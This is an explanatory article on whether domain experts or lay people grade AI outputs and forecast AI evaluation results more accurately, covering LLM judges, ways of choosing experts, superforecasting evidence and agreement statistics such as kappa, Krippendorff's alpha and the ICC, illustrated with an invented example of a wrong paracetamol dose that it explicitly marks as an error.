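# Are domain experts more accurate than lay raters at grading AI outputs and forecasting evaluation results?

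## Grading AI outputs and forecasting evaluation results: the two tasks

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Testers give the system a set of tasks, collect its outputs, grade them by a rule and report the results, usually as a score. A benchmark is an evaluation whose tasks and grading rule stay fixed, so that different systems can be given the same test. Most of the systems evaluated are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from a lot of text and then write answers to whatever a user types.

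Graders read an AI output and give it a mark, or say which of two outputs they prefer. Forecasters predict how an AI system will score on a test before the test takes place. Whether domain experts (people with training or professional experience in the subject) do either task more accurately than lay people matters in practice because experts are scarce and charge more. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) call expert graders the gold standard for judging quality and name their cost as a main bottleneck in testing.

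### Why an answer key is often not enough

Some outputs need no human grader. For example, a program can check multiple-choice answers against a key. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published by the US standards agency NIST in January 2026, recommends automated tests particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

AI outputs are harder to grade when many different responses could be correct. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, calls such tests open-ended evaluations. Suppose the answer key to a question about painkillers reads "1,000 mg". A program that searches for those characters will reject "two 500 mg tablets", which is the same dose, and accept "1,000 mg every hour", which is dangerous. According to *Evaluating Large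 Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), sound clinical answers differ in wording, order and detail, and one answer can mix correct and incorrect statements. Removing the answer options can also change the question. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), researchers turned closed exam questions into open ones and found 20 AI answers based on a different but valid reading of the question, mostly because the conversion had removed context.

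So a person or an LLM judge, which is a large language model that testers use to grade outputs, has to read the answer. Testers often provide a rubric, a written list of criteria, so that different graders look at the same things. In the Polish study, human annotators tended to reject an answer with an important error anywhere in it, while LLM judges tended to accept an answer that contained the expected information, regardless of any other errors.

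### Where human grades go

The most visible use of grading is the benchmark score. The score can be calculated directly from raters' marks, or human judgement can enter one step earlier. For HealthBench, a benchmark of open-ended medical questions, panels of clinicians wrote the criteria for each question, and an LLM judge applies them.

Developers also use grades to train LLMs. In training by human feedback, raters pick the better of two outputs. Developers fit a second model to these choices so that it predicts which output a rater would prefer, then adjust the LLM until its outputs score well on that prediction. Training therefore does nothing to discourage mistakes that raters regularly overlook. Some developers now train on rubric scores instead. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rubrics Fail* that this approach has the same weakness, because neither training nor testing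 penalises an error that leaves the rubric score unchanged.

Human grades are also used to check LLM judges. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The results of such checks depend heavily on which quality is being judged. *CQA-Eval* (2025) found that an LLM judge agreed with clinical experts on correctness and relevance about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found that LLM judges performed at or barely above chance at telling complete medical answers from incomplete ones. Dev and colleagues report that in several cases their simplest LLM graders matched or beat non-expert people, at less than a thousandth of the cost. However, they measured performance against experts' grades, so the comparison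 assumes the experts were accurate.

### One wrong dose

An adult with a mild headache asks a chatbot what to do. The answer is fluent and considerate. It suggests rest and water, and tells the user to see a doctor if the pain is sudden and severe. In the middle it recommends taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol. The usual single dose for an adult is 500 to 1,000 mg. (The dose comes from Farrow and colleagues, who use it to illustrate a dosage error; the grades and forecasts that follow are invented.)

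Suppose a physician and a patient each grade an AI's answer to a medical question from 1 to 5. The physician notices that the dose is wrong and gives the answer a 2. The patient reads it carefully but doesn't know the right dose, and gives it a 5 because it addresses the question, is easy to follow and contains nothing that looks odd to them. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, where lay participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as answers written by doctors.

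The physician and the lay rater may both be correct if the 2 is for medical accuracy and the 5 is for ease of understanding. When experts and lay people choose what to grade, they pick different qualities. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) asked both groups to write criteria for AI answers on nutrition and mathematics teaching. The experts wrote mostly about facts, and the lay users mostly about usability and presentation. Researchers sometimes assign the groups different qualities to rate. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same 90 AI answers to patients' questions, but the physicians rated accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay people rated actionability, clarity and trustworthiness. Comparing such ratings cannot show which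 group is more accurate.

Even a physician may miss a dosing error, because finding an error in an otherwise sensible answer is harder than confirming one that someone else has pointed out. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers marked errors in chatbot answers, section by section. An individual annotator flagged only about a fifth of the sections that counted as erroneous after medical experts had reviewed the disputed ones.

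An LLM judge with a rubric could also pass the answer. Farrow and colleagues took AI answers to medical benchmark questions, inserted a single error into each and had an LLM judge score both versions against the benchmark's own rubric. The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the original outscored the altered version at a rate of 0.599, counting a tie as half a win, while chance would give 0.5. Dosage errors were among those the rubrics were worst at detecting, because someone writing a rubric in advance cannot list every number that an answer might get wrong. Yet the clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed strongly that such errors could change a patient's care. But in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), LLM judges with access to the full record of a clinical task did relatively well on medication errors, though one model still failed to flag four of nine tenfold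 overdoses.

For the forecasting task, the developer announces a successor to the chatbot, and a tester asks the physician and the patient what share of 200 questions about medicines the new model will answer with a correct dose. The physician, still thinking about the paracetamol, says 70%, and the patient says 85%. The new model then answers the questions, and pharmacists check each dose against published tables. They find that 176 of the 200 answers (88%) give a correct dose, so the patient's forecast was off by 3 percentage points and the physician's by 18.

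This example shows that the two tasks call for different knowledge. A grader had to know the dose of paracetamol to catch the error. Forecasting the score would have been easier for someone who knew how earlier models did on similar questions and how quickly scores have been rising, and a medical degree teaches neither. Someone who is a domain expert when grading may therefore be a lay person when forecasting. One question can't show who forecasts better, though, since either forecaster could have been lucky.

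### What each judgement is scored against

A forecast can eventually be checked against an outcome. The 88% result does not depend on what the physician or the patient thought, and anyone can compute how far a forecast was from it. Forecasters often give probabilities, such as a 30% chance that the model scores above 90%, and scoring rules exist for those too. The physician will find out that the 70% forecast was too low, but the patient may never be told that a grade of 5 was too high.

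Judging that the patient's grade was too high requires a reference grade, the grade treated as correct when measuring a rater's accuracy. Researchers can sometimes fix it in advance by planting the error themselves. In *MedHalu*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) instructed an LLM to write plausible wrong answers to health questions, so each answer had a label before any rater saw it. Planting an error establishes that a statement is false, but not how much the falsehood matters. When Farrow and colleagues showed their planted errors to 12 clinical reviewers, the reviewers judged in about 80% of reviews that the error would change diagnosis or treatment. Researchers can also use published sources, which work well for checking a paracetamol dose but less well for judging whether an answer conveyed enough urgency. In Cecil and Freedman's data, fact-checkers working from published sources and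 medical experts drawing on their training reached the same verdict on 73% of disputed sections.

The reference grade is very often a combination of other people's grades. Shekar and colleagues had four physicians say whether each AI answer was accurate, with 3 points for "yes", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no", and classed an answer as highly accurate if it scored at least 10 points out of 12. If three physicians on such a panel missed the problem with the dose in the headache answer and said "yes", while the fourth caught it and said "no", the total would be 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10, and the answer would pass. But the study also describes the rule in words, and that version doesn't allow any "no", so the headache answer would fail. The patient's grade of 5 is therefore about right under the points version but badly wrong under the version in words.

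Cecil and Freedman measured how far such choices can move a result. They scored the same flags from one LLM judge against two sets of reference grades. The first set kept only the sections on which all the initial annotators agreed, and just six of these counted as errors. Against this set, 2% of the judge's flags were correct. The second set added medical experts' rulings on disputed sections, including those that only the LLM judge had flagged, and 90% of the flags were then correct. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the judge's own flags helped decide which sections the experts reviewed, and fresh runs of the same judge did less well. Still, most of the difference between the two figures comes from errors that all the annotators had missed.

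Raters agree when they give the same grades, and they are accurate when their grades are close to the reference grade. Raters who all overlook the same overdose agree perfectly but are inaccurate. Experts do not always agree either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts' labels matched 93% of the time on texts that different LLMs labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts the LLMs labelled differently. The paper does not treat expert labels as a gold standard. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) does not treat the ratings of its three communication specialists as a gold standard either, but it still uses their median rating as its point of comparison, presumably because nothing better was available.

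This problem partly affects forecasts too, because an evaluation's result is based on grades. Suppose the tester had replaced the pharmacists with an LLM judge whose rubric didn't mention doses. The new model might then have scored 97% with exactly the same answers, and both forecasts would have been off by 9 more points. A person who forecasts an evaluation result is therefore predicting the grades the answers will receive, including grades that are wrong because the graders missed something.

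### Four views

People who work on these questions hold several views about whose judgement to trust. One is that graders need expertise to see errors, since a reader who doesn't know the correct dose of a drug can't tell that a stated dose is wrong. Another is that pooled lay judgement is good enough, because averaging several raters' scores or taking a majority vote cancels many of their separate mistakes and may cost less than hiring one expert. Some hold that tested skill at judging matters more than domain knowledge. They would choose graders by their results on answers with known faults, and forecasters by their record, whatever their profession. For qualities such as clarity or comfort, some take the users' own view as the standard, so experts cannot be more accurate than users.

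That last view is about what the reference grade should be, while the dispute between experts, pooled lay raters and tested judges is about who comes closest to a reference grade that has already been set. Pooling helps only where raters make different mistakes, so a case for pooling has to show that they do. If ten patients grading the headache answer all lack the same fact, their average grade is still a 5. Taking users as the standard is also difficult because they may not agree with each other. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), pairs of lay people rated emotional support from LLMs on three qualities, and their agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

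## Who counts as an expert

The physician who graded the headache answer counted as an expert because of a medical degree. A researcher could instead have picked someone who has treated headaches for twenty years, publishes on painkillers, is recommended by other doctors, or has passed a test on finding errors in medical advice. These could be five different people, and researchers don't always report which criterion they used. The German science news service idw, announcing a review of how futures researchers find their experts, notes that it is often unclear how someone came to be called an expert.

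### Credentials, experience and reputation

A degree or licence shows that someone once passed exams in the subject. It is easy to check, and it excludes most people who lack basic knowledge. But it usually covers a much broader field than the question at hand. A pathologist and a family doctor may hold the same medical degree, although only the family doctor advises people about headaches every week.

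Choosing experts by years of practice finds people who have seen many cases, but whether they have learned from those cases depends on feedback. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of weather forecasters, who get better with experience and find out within days whether they were right. A doctor who gives poor advice about a headache may never find out, because the patient may not come back.

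Publications and citations select people whose research other researchers use. They are easy to count, but they favour long careers, and someone can write a hundred papers on how the body absorbs a drug without ever treating a patient. Nomination by peers can draw on things no CV shows, such as who gets called in for difficult cases, but colleagues may just be going by the CV.

Burgman and colleagues tested how well reputation predicts accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 professionals from fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Some had decades of experience, while others were relative novices. The participants first introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute each. They then rated everyone present, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would do on questions about the group's field. Finally, they answered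 five to ten factual questions whose answers the researchers knew.

The participants largely agreed on who the experts were. Peer ratings rose with years of experience in every workshop, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and people's ratings of themselves were similar to their colleagues' ratings of them. But the ratings were only weakly related to accuracy. Participants in each workshop answered the questions twice, before and after a discussion. Higher-rated people tended to be more accurate in nine of the resulting twelve comparisons, but the correlation never exceeded 0.47 and was never statistically significant.

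The paper concludes that qualifications, track records and experience are often poor guides to performance. That is somewhat stronger than the data allow. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to count as significant, so these workshops could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The paper also tabulates correlations with accuracy only for peer ratings, not separately for years of experience or publications. Still, every group contained at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, and nobody could have identified that person from the ratings.

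### Tests and track records

A qualifying test selects people who can already do something close to the task. For graders, the test might involve marking answers with known faults. For people estimating unknown quantities, the best-known version is Cooke's method, also called the classical model. Experts answer questions from their own field and state how confident they are. The researchers already know the answers, and they give more weight to the experts who did well. *Respectability looming for expert judgment*, an article in Resources, cites a 2013 study that used the method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels.

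A test of expertise can fail because its questions don't resemble the real task. For example, a test on drug doses would be a poor way to find people who can forecast a chatbot's score. Whoever writes the test must also know the answers, which is difficult in the fields where people disagree most.

Choosing experts by track record favors people who have done the task well. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) studied two seasons of a forecasting tournament on world events. Early on, when the forecasters had made few predictions, psychological measures taken beforehand helped identify who would be accurate, and intelligence was the most consistent of these. As results came in, past accuracy became the better predictor. So a track record is valuable once it exists, but it doesn't help in choosing among newcomers.

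Track records can also mislead. Forecasters in a tournament often choose which questions to answer and when, and questions get easier as the deadline approaches because more is known. Someone who answers easy questions in the final week will look better than an equally skilled person who answers hard ones three months ahead. Himmelstein and colleagues found that adjusting for question difficulty and forecast timing measured skill better than simpler scores. Graders rarely have a track record, because checking each of their past grades would require a reference grade.

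### An index that needs no answer key

Experts tend to work where nobody has an answer key. As *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out, that is why people need experts in the first place. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index is an attempt to measure expertise anyway. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that an expert judge must do two things: respond differently to different cases, and respond similarly to similar ones. The index divides a measure of the first ability, discrimination, by a measure of failure at the second, inconsistency:

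CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Calculating it requires each judge to evaluate the same cases more than once. Suppose three people grade three AI answers about headaches on a scale of 1 to 10, then grade them again a month later. Answer A recommends the 2,000 mg dose. Answer B gives a safe dose but leaves out an important warning. Answer C is correct and complete.

| Grader | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
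|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Patient | 4, 6 | 5, 7 | 6, 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Copy editor | 8, 9 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |

The physician's average grades for the three answers are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5, and the overall average is 5.5. The distances from the overall average are 3, 0 and 3, and their squares add up to 18. Multiplying by the number of times each answer was graded (2) and dividing by the number of answers minus one (also 2) gives a discrimination of 18. Each of the physician's six grades is 0.5 away from the average for that answer, so the six squares add up to 1.5. Dividing by 3 (the number of answers times one less than the number of times each was graded) gives an inconsistency of 0.5. The index is discrimination divided by inconsistency, or 18 ÷ 0.5 = 36.

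The patient's index is 1, so the patient's grades differ about as much between two readings of the same answer as between different answers. The copy editor scores 36, the same as the physician, but ranks the answers in the opposite order. Perhaps the copy editor rewards confident prose, and the answer with the overdose is the most confident. The index can't detect this because it is calculated without the right answers. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Criteria for performance evaluation* that a high CWS is necessary for expertise but not sufficient, because a judge who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can also score high.

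Weiss and colleagues tested the index on two tasks where they could also measure accuracy. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target. Participants' rankings by CWS and by accuracy correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting. Ranking people by how close they were to the group's average response matched accuracy more closely, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89. However, this measure fails when the group shares a mistake. For example, among patients who don't know the dose, the physician would look like the worst grader.

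Results with real professionals are mixed. Weiss and Shanteau's original studies found that the CWS index separated experts from non-experts. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios, and found no significant difference between the three groups' CWS scores. Flight experience was also unrelated to the scores. Flying more may not improve this kind of judgement, or the index may not measure what pilots know, and the CWS scores alone can't show which.

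CWS also requires repeatable tasks. A grader who remembers the first grade may repeat it and so look more consistent than they are. CWS is therefore more useful for rejecting graders of AI outputs than for selecting them. A grader with a very low score is unreliable whatever the right answers are, but one with a high score still needs to be checked against some outputs with known faults.

### Subject knowledge and forecasting skill

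Forecasting has its own kind of expert, chosen only for accuracy. In 2011 the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, launched a tournament in which research teams competed to forecast world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, looked for unusually accurate individuals among its volunteers and called them superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines a superforecaster as someone who either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of the tournament or was added by the company that runs Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, after being highly accurate there. Most qualified through the tournament. Some people in the top 2% of any single year will have been lucky, but the paper cites research showing that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years.

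This rule does not require knowledge of a subject, and superforecasters became famous for reportedly beating professionals who had it. The usual claim is that they were 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts with access to classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, reviews the evidence. Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public. They found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts, and in the best of these, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

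People usually support the 30% claim by citing a study by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared analysts with the Good Judgment Project's forecasters on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The analysts used a prediction market, where they traded shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price served as the group's forecast. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters stated probabilities, which a statistical method combined by giving more weight to people with better records and then pushing the result closer to 0% or 100%. These combined forecasts were 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market.

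So the two groups differed in both who made the forecasts and how the forecasts were pooled. Leech and Yagudin found that when both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), written for the think tank IFP, they put the like-for-like advantage at 10% and say it was not statistically significant. A simple average of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts was notably worse than the intelligence community's.

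Leech and Yagudin also had to correct their own review, which originally said that superforecasters outperformed the intelligence community. A reader objected that the winning method had combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary participants with those of a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin changed the wording to credit the project's best method of combining forecasts, and within a week Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, later wrote that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. The closest evidence they offer is an indirect comparison from a year later, when a market made up only of superforecasters was about as accurate as the statistical method that had beaten the analysts.

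It isn't clear that the analysts, who had security clearances, were domain experts either. Another reader of the review pointed out that the analysts chose which questions to answer, so a specialist in the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The comparison of "forecasters" and "experts" could then have been between two groups of generalists.

A study of 217 questions about infectious diseases better separates subject knowledge from forecasting skill. According to the IFP article, experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. All of these experts had volunteered to make forecasts, so experts in general might have done worse. But the result suggests that subject knowledge and forecasting skill each improve accuracy. Leech and Yagudin suspected that subject knowledge might matter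 more in a technical field such as machine learning, and suggested recruiting machine learning professionals who are keen on forecasting. They gave this only 40% confidence.

### A mixed panel of AI experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, combines several of these criteria. Its first report, by Murphy and colleagues, counts 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys in 2025:

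| Group, by current job | Number |
|---|---|
| AI policy experts | 119 |
| Computer scientists | 76 |
| AI industry employees | 76 |
| Economists | 68 |

The organisers wanted the people policymakers were most likely to consult. They invited highly cited computer scientists, people who had written top-rated conference papers, leading economists, people who had worked on major AI models or at well-funded AI companies, research staff at policy institutes, and people from TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. Invitees could recommend others, who had to meet one of the existing criteria or have enough citations. None of these criteria required a record of accurate forecasts, and the panel has a separate group of 60 superforecasters for that.

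The people who accepted differed somewhat from those invited. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources to do good, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents, under a broad definition that included anyone working on AI safety. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for such differences, which barely changed the overall results. Panels also lose members over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey and the eighth, in April and May 2026.

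LEAP asks about many subjects, so the same person can be an expert on one question and not on the next. Its early surveys covered difficult mathematics problems, electricity use, new drugs and AI companionship. An economist who knows a lot about how quickly firms adopt new technology may know very little about how a mathematics benchmark works. Most of the "experts" whose predictions of benchmark scores LEAP reports are not computer scientists.

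### Who counts as a lay person

"Lay" covers just as wide a range, from crowdworkers hurrying through a batch of grading tasks to the more committed members of LEAP's public group. That group had about 1,400 members, most of them from an online platform where people take part in studies for pay. The organisers mainly invited people who had already been highly engaged in demanding projects lasting several weeks. They weighted the answers to match the US population on age, income, education and other characteristics, but this does not make the participants typical in effort. The median member spent 29 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters.

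Students are harder to classify. The geography students in the pilot study had no particular reason to know about flying, but a finance student could be an amateur compared with a professional analyst and an expert compared with most of the public. Even people with doctorates can be put in the "lay" role. In the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts predicted political events no better than "dilettantes". Leech checked the book and found that the dilettantes also had PhDs and were forecasting outside their own specialty, though people often cite the result as evidence that amateurs can match experts. Undergraduates did far worse than the experts.

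Frequent users of AI may lack expertise in a subject but have relevant experience with AI itself. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may know no more medicine than someone who has never tried one, but has probably caught it making things up and may have noticed how quickly new versions improve. That experience could make the daily user a more suspicious grader and a better forecaster of the next model's score, although regular use could also make them more trusting. A study that records only whether its lay raters have medical training would put both people in the same group.

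## How the accuracy of a grade or a forecast is scored

Researchers score a grader by comparing two sets of grades for the same answers. The result is called agreement if both sets come from raters, and accuracy if one set is the reference grades. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers with the same grade in both sets.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a physician and a pharmacist each mark the same 100 chatbot answers about medicines as a pass or a fail.

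| | Pharmacist passes | Pharmacist fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician passes | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Physician fails | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 92 of 100 answers, so percent agreement is 92%. But of the ten answers that at least one of them failed, both failed only two. Agreement is high mostly because both graders pass nearly every answer.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each grader passes 94% of the answers. If both had picked those answers at random, they would have passed the same answer 88.36% of the time (0.94 × 0.94) and failed the same answer 0.36% of the time (0.06 × 0.06), so chance alone would produce 88.72% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining gap that the graders closed:

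kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.92 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the extreme example of a text of over 19,000 words in which only about 200 belong to passages about renaming a gene. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of the text.

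Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad answers as well as on the graders. If the physician and the pharmacist had both passed 46 answers, both failed 46 and disagreed on the other 8, each passing 4, agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. In a real example from *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, ten physicians marked answers from five LLMs as correct or incorrect. On average, two physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was lower for the small model, at 0.618 compared with 0.656. The physicians judged only 13.6% of the small model's answers correct, so two graders who usually said "incorrect" would often have agreed by chance.

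The German study therefore also reports PABAK, a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50% whatever the mix. PABAK is 0.783 for the small model and 0.659 for the larger one, which reverses the order again. Percent agreement and PABAK are better measures of how often a second physician would change a mark, while kappa is better for measuring whether the physicians can tell good answers from bad ones.

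Basic kappa counts every mismatch the same, which suits pass/fail grades but not a scale from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa counts large differences more heavily, as *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals* explains in a review of how clinicians read fetal heart traces. The difference is often squared, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1, and the physician's 2 against the patient's 5 for the headache answer counts as 9.

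Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off for a good kappa. The most familiar labels come from Landis and Koch, who called 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses these labels but calls them arbitrary. According to Artstein, computational linguists have mostly settled on 0.8 as the threshold for reliable grading, though they accept somewhat lower values in some circumstances. The German physicians' average kappa of 0.612 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but well below 0.8. Artstein also warns that "kappa" can refer to several statistics that define chance agreement differently, most often Cohen's or Fleiss's, so a study needs to specify which one it used.

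### More than two graders, and numerical scales

Cohen's kappa compares two graders who have both graded everything. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of graders, copes with missing grades and works on several kinds of scale. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) gives an example in which two people, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0 and six are 1. Two labels drawn at random from the 20 would differ 44.2% of the time, and Meg's and Owen's labels differ on 40% of the items. Alpha is therefore 1 − (0.400 ÷ 0.442), or 0.095, which means their agreement is barely better than chance.

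Alpha also depends on how the researcher measures the distance between two grades. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four people sort 12 items into categories numbered 1 to 5. The same grades give an alpha of 0.743 if the numbers are only names, so that every mismatch counts the same, and 0.849 if they are points on a scale, so that near misses count less.

Percent agreement and alpha differed widely in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which tested LLMs on 24 papers about whether a virus resembling one found in mice causes breast cancer. Three experts, from a panel of seven clinicians and scientists, answered the same questions about each paper. At least two of the three chose the same answer on 310 of 336 multiple-choice items (92.26%), but alpha was only 0.34. The researchers attributed the low alpha to having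 so few raters per item, which gives a single different answer a large effect, and designed their own measures instead.

Their explanation is reasonable, but the 92.26% is also a generous measure of agreement. When two experts match and the third differs, the item counts toward that figure, but only one of the three pairs agrees, and alpha is based on pairs. Two of three experts can also easily match by chance. The experts had four options on 12 of the 14 multiple-choice questions, three on one and two on the other. Three people choosing at random among four options will produce at least one match 62.5% of the time, and with two options a match is certain. Across all 14 questions, random answers would reach this kind of consensus on about 66% of items, and on more if people favored some options over others.

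The low alpha may exaggerate the disagreement. Ten of the questions asked whether a paper supported a particular criterion for causing cancer. An expert could answer that the paper had not examined the criterion or that its findings were inconclusive, and both answers scored 0. If alpha counts all mismatches equally, a disagreement between those two answers lowers it as much as one expert seeing support where another sees a refutation. The researchers reported direct contradictions of that kind on only four items.

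A single figure can also hide differences between kinds of output. Artstein describes a study in which four people rated the responses of a question-answering character from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (fully coherent). About half of the responses were off-topic ones, which the character gave when it had probably not understood the question. Alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for responses that tried to answer the question, but 0.097 for off-topic responses. The overall figure was high because the raters could tell the two kinds apart, but they barely agreed on which off-topic responses were better.

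For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random noise. Suppose a physician scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a patient scores each one point higher. A "consistency" ICC ignores this constant difference and equals 1, while an "absolute agreement" ICC includes it and equals 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, along with an older third version, because a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value is a sign that some raters are systematically harsher than others.

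An ICC can describe one rater's scores or the average of many raters' scores, and the two values can differ greatly. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people rated six items for accuracy. The ICC was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of all 265. The second figure is also a consistency ICC, so it ignores differences in how generously raters score. Under Koo and Li's guideline, summarised in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.9 are excellent, so the same ratings are poor by the first figure and excellent by the second. Koo and Li recommend that researchers report which version they used, along with a confidence interval.

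### From agreement to accuracy

If the pharmacist's grades in the first table are the reference, the physician is 92% accurate. But the physician caught only two of the six bad answers. Someone who passed all 100 answers without reading them would be 94% accurate.

The grader who read nothing would have a kappa of 0, no better than chance. Reporting two figures is often clearer: the share of bad answers a grader caught and the share of good answers the grader wrongly failed. These are 33% and 4% for the physician, and both are 0% for the person who read nothing. Separating them matters when comparing experts with lay people. Most answers from a good AI system contain no serious error, so a patient who trusts every answer can match an expert's overall accuracy while missing every mistake.

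### When experts supply the reference grades

Scoring experts against reference grades that they also supplied inflates their measured accuracy. Suppose three physicians each toss a coin to grade every answer, and a researcher uses their majority vote as the reference. A physician differs from the majority only when both colleagues get the opposite result, which happens a quarter of the time, so each physician scores 75%. A patient who also tosses a coin scores 50%. The physicians lead by 25 percentage points even though none of the grades depend on what the answers say.

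The easiest remedy is to leave the expert being scored out of the reference. The coin-tossing physicians would then fall to 50%, the same as the patient. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* compared each of its ten physicians with the majority view of the other nine. The average kappa was 0.709, higher than the 0.612 between pairs of physicians, because a majority of nine contains fewer individual errors than one physician's grades.

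The choice of comparison also affected how good the LLM judges looked. The best of them reached a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' majority view, which would seem better than a typical physician when compared with 0.612 but slightly worse when compared with 0.709. Even here, the physicians were not fully independent of one another, because all ten could see the answer printed on the original flashcard, which may have made their grades more similar.

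Leaving one expert out doesn't correct for mistakes that experts share. Suppose a panel of physicians wrongly grades ten answers out of 100 because they all learned the same outdated rule. Another physician makes the same ten mistakes and five others. A patient grades those ten answers correctly but makes 15 mistakes elsewhere. Both grade 85 answers correctly, but measured against the panel's grades, the physician is 95% accurate and the patient 75%.

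Researchers can also ask an independent adjudicator to settle disputes, ideally one who doesn't know who gave which grade. For most questions, the German study used two physicians and brought in a tenth panel member when they did not produce a majority. The tenth physician's vote settled 2,537 of 2,770 such grades, or 91.6%. This figure gives little support for the final grades, because a third vote always breaks a one-to-one tie unless the third person declines to judge. It mostly shows that the tenth physician was usually willing to give an opinion. Adjudicating only the disputes also leaves in place any error that everyone missed, which was the main problem in Cecil and Freedman's data.

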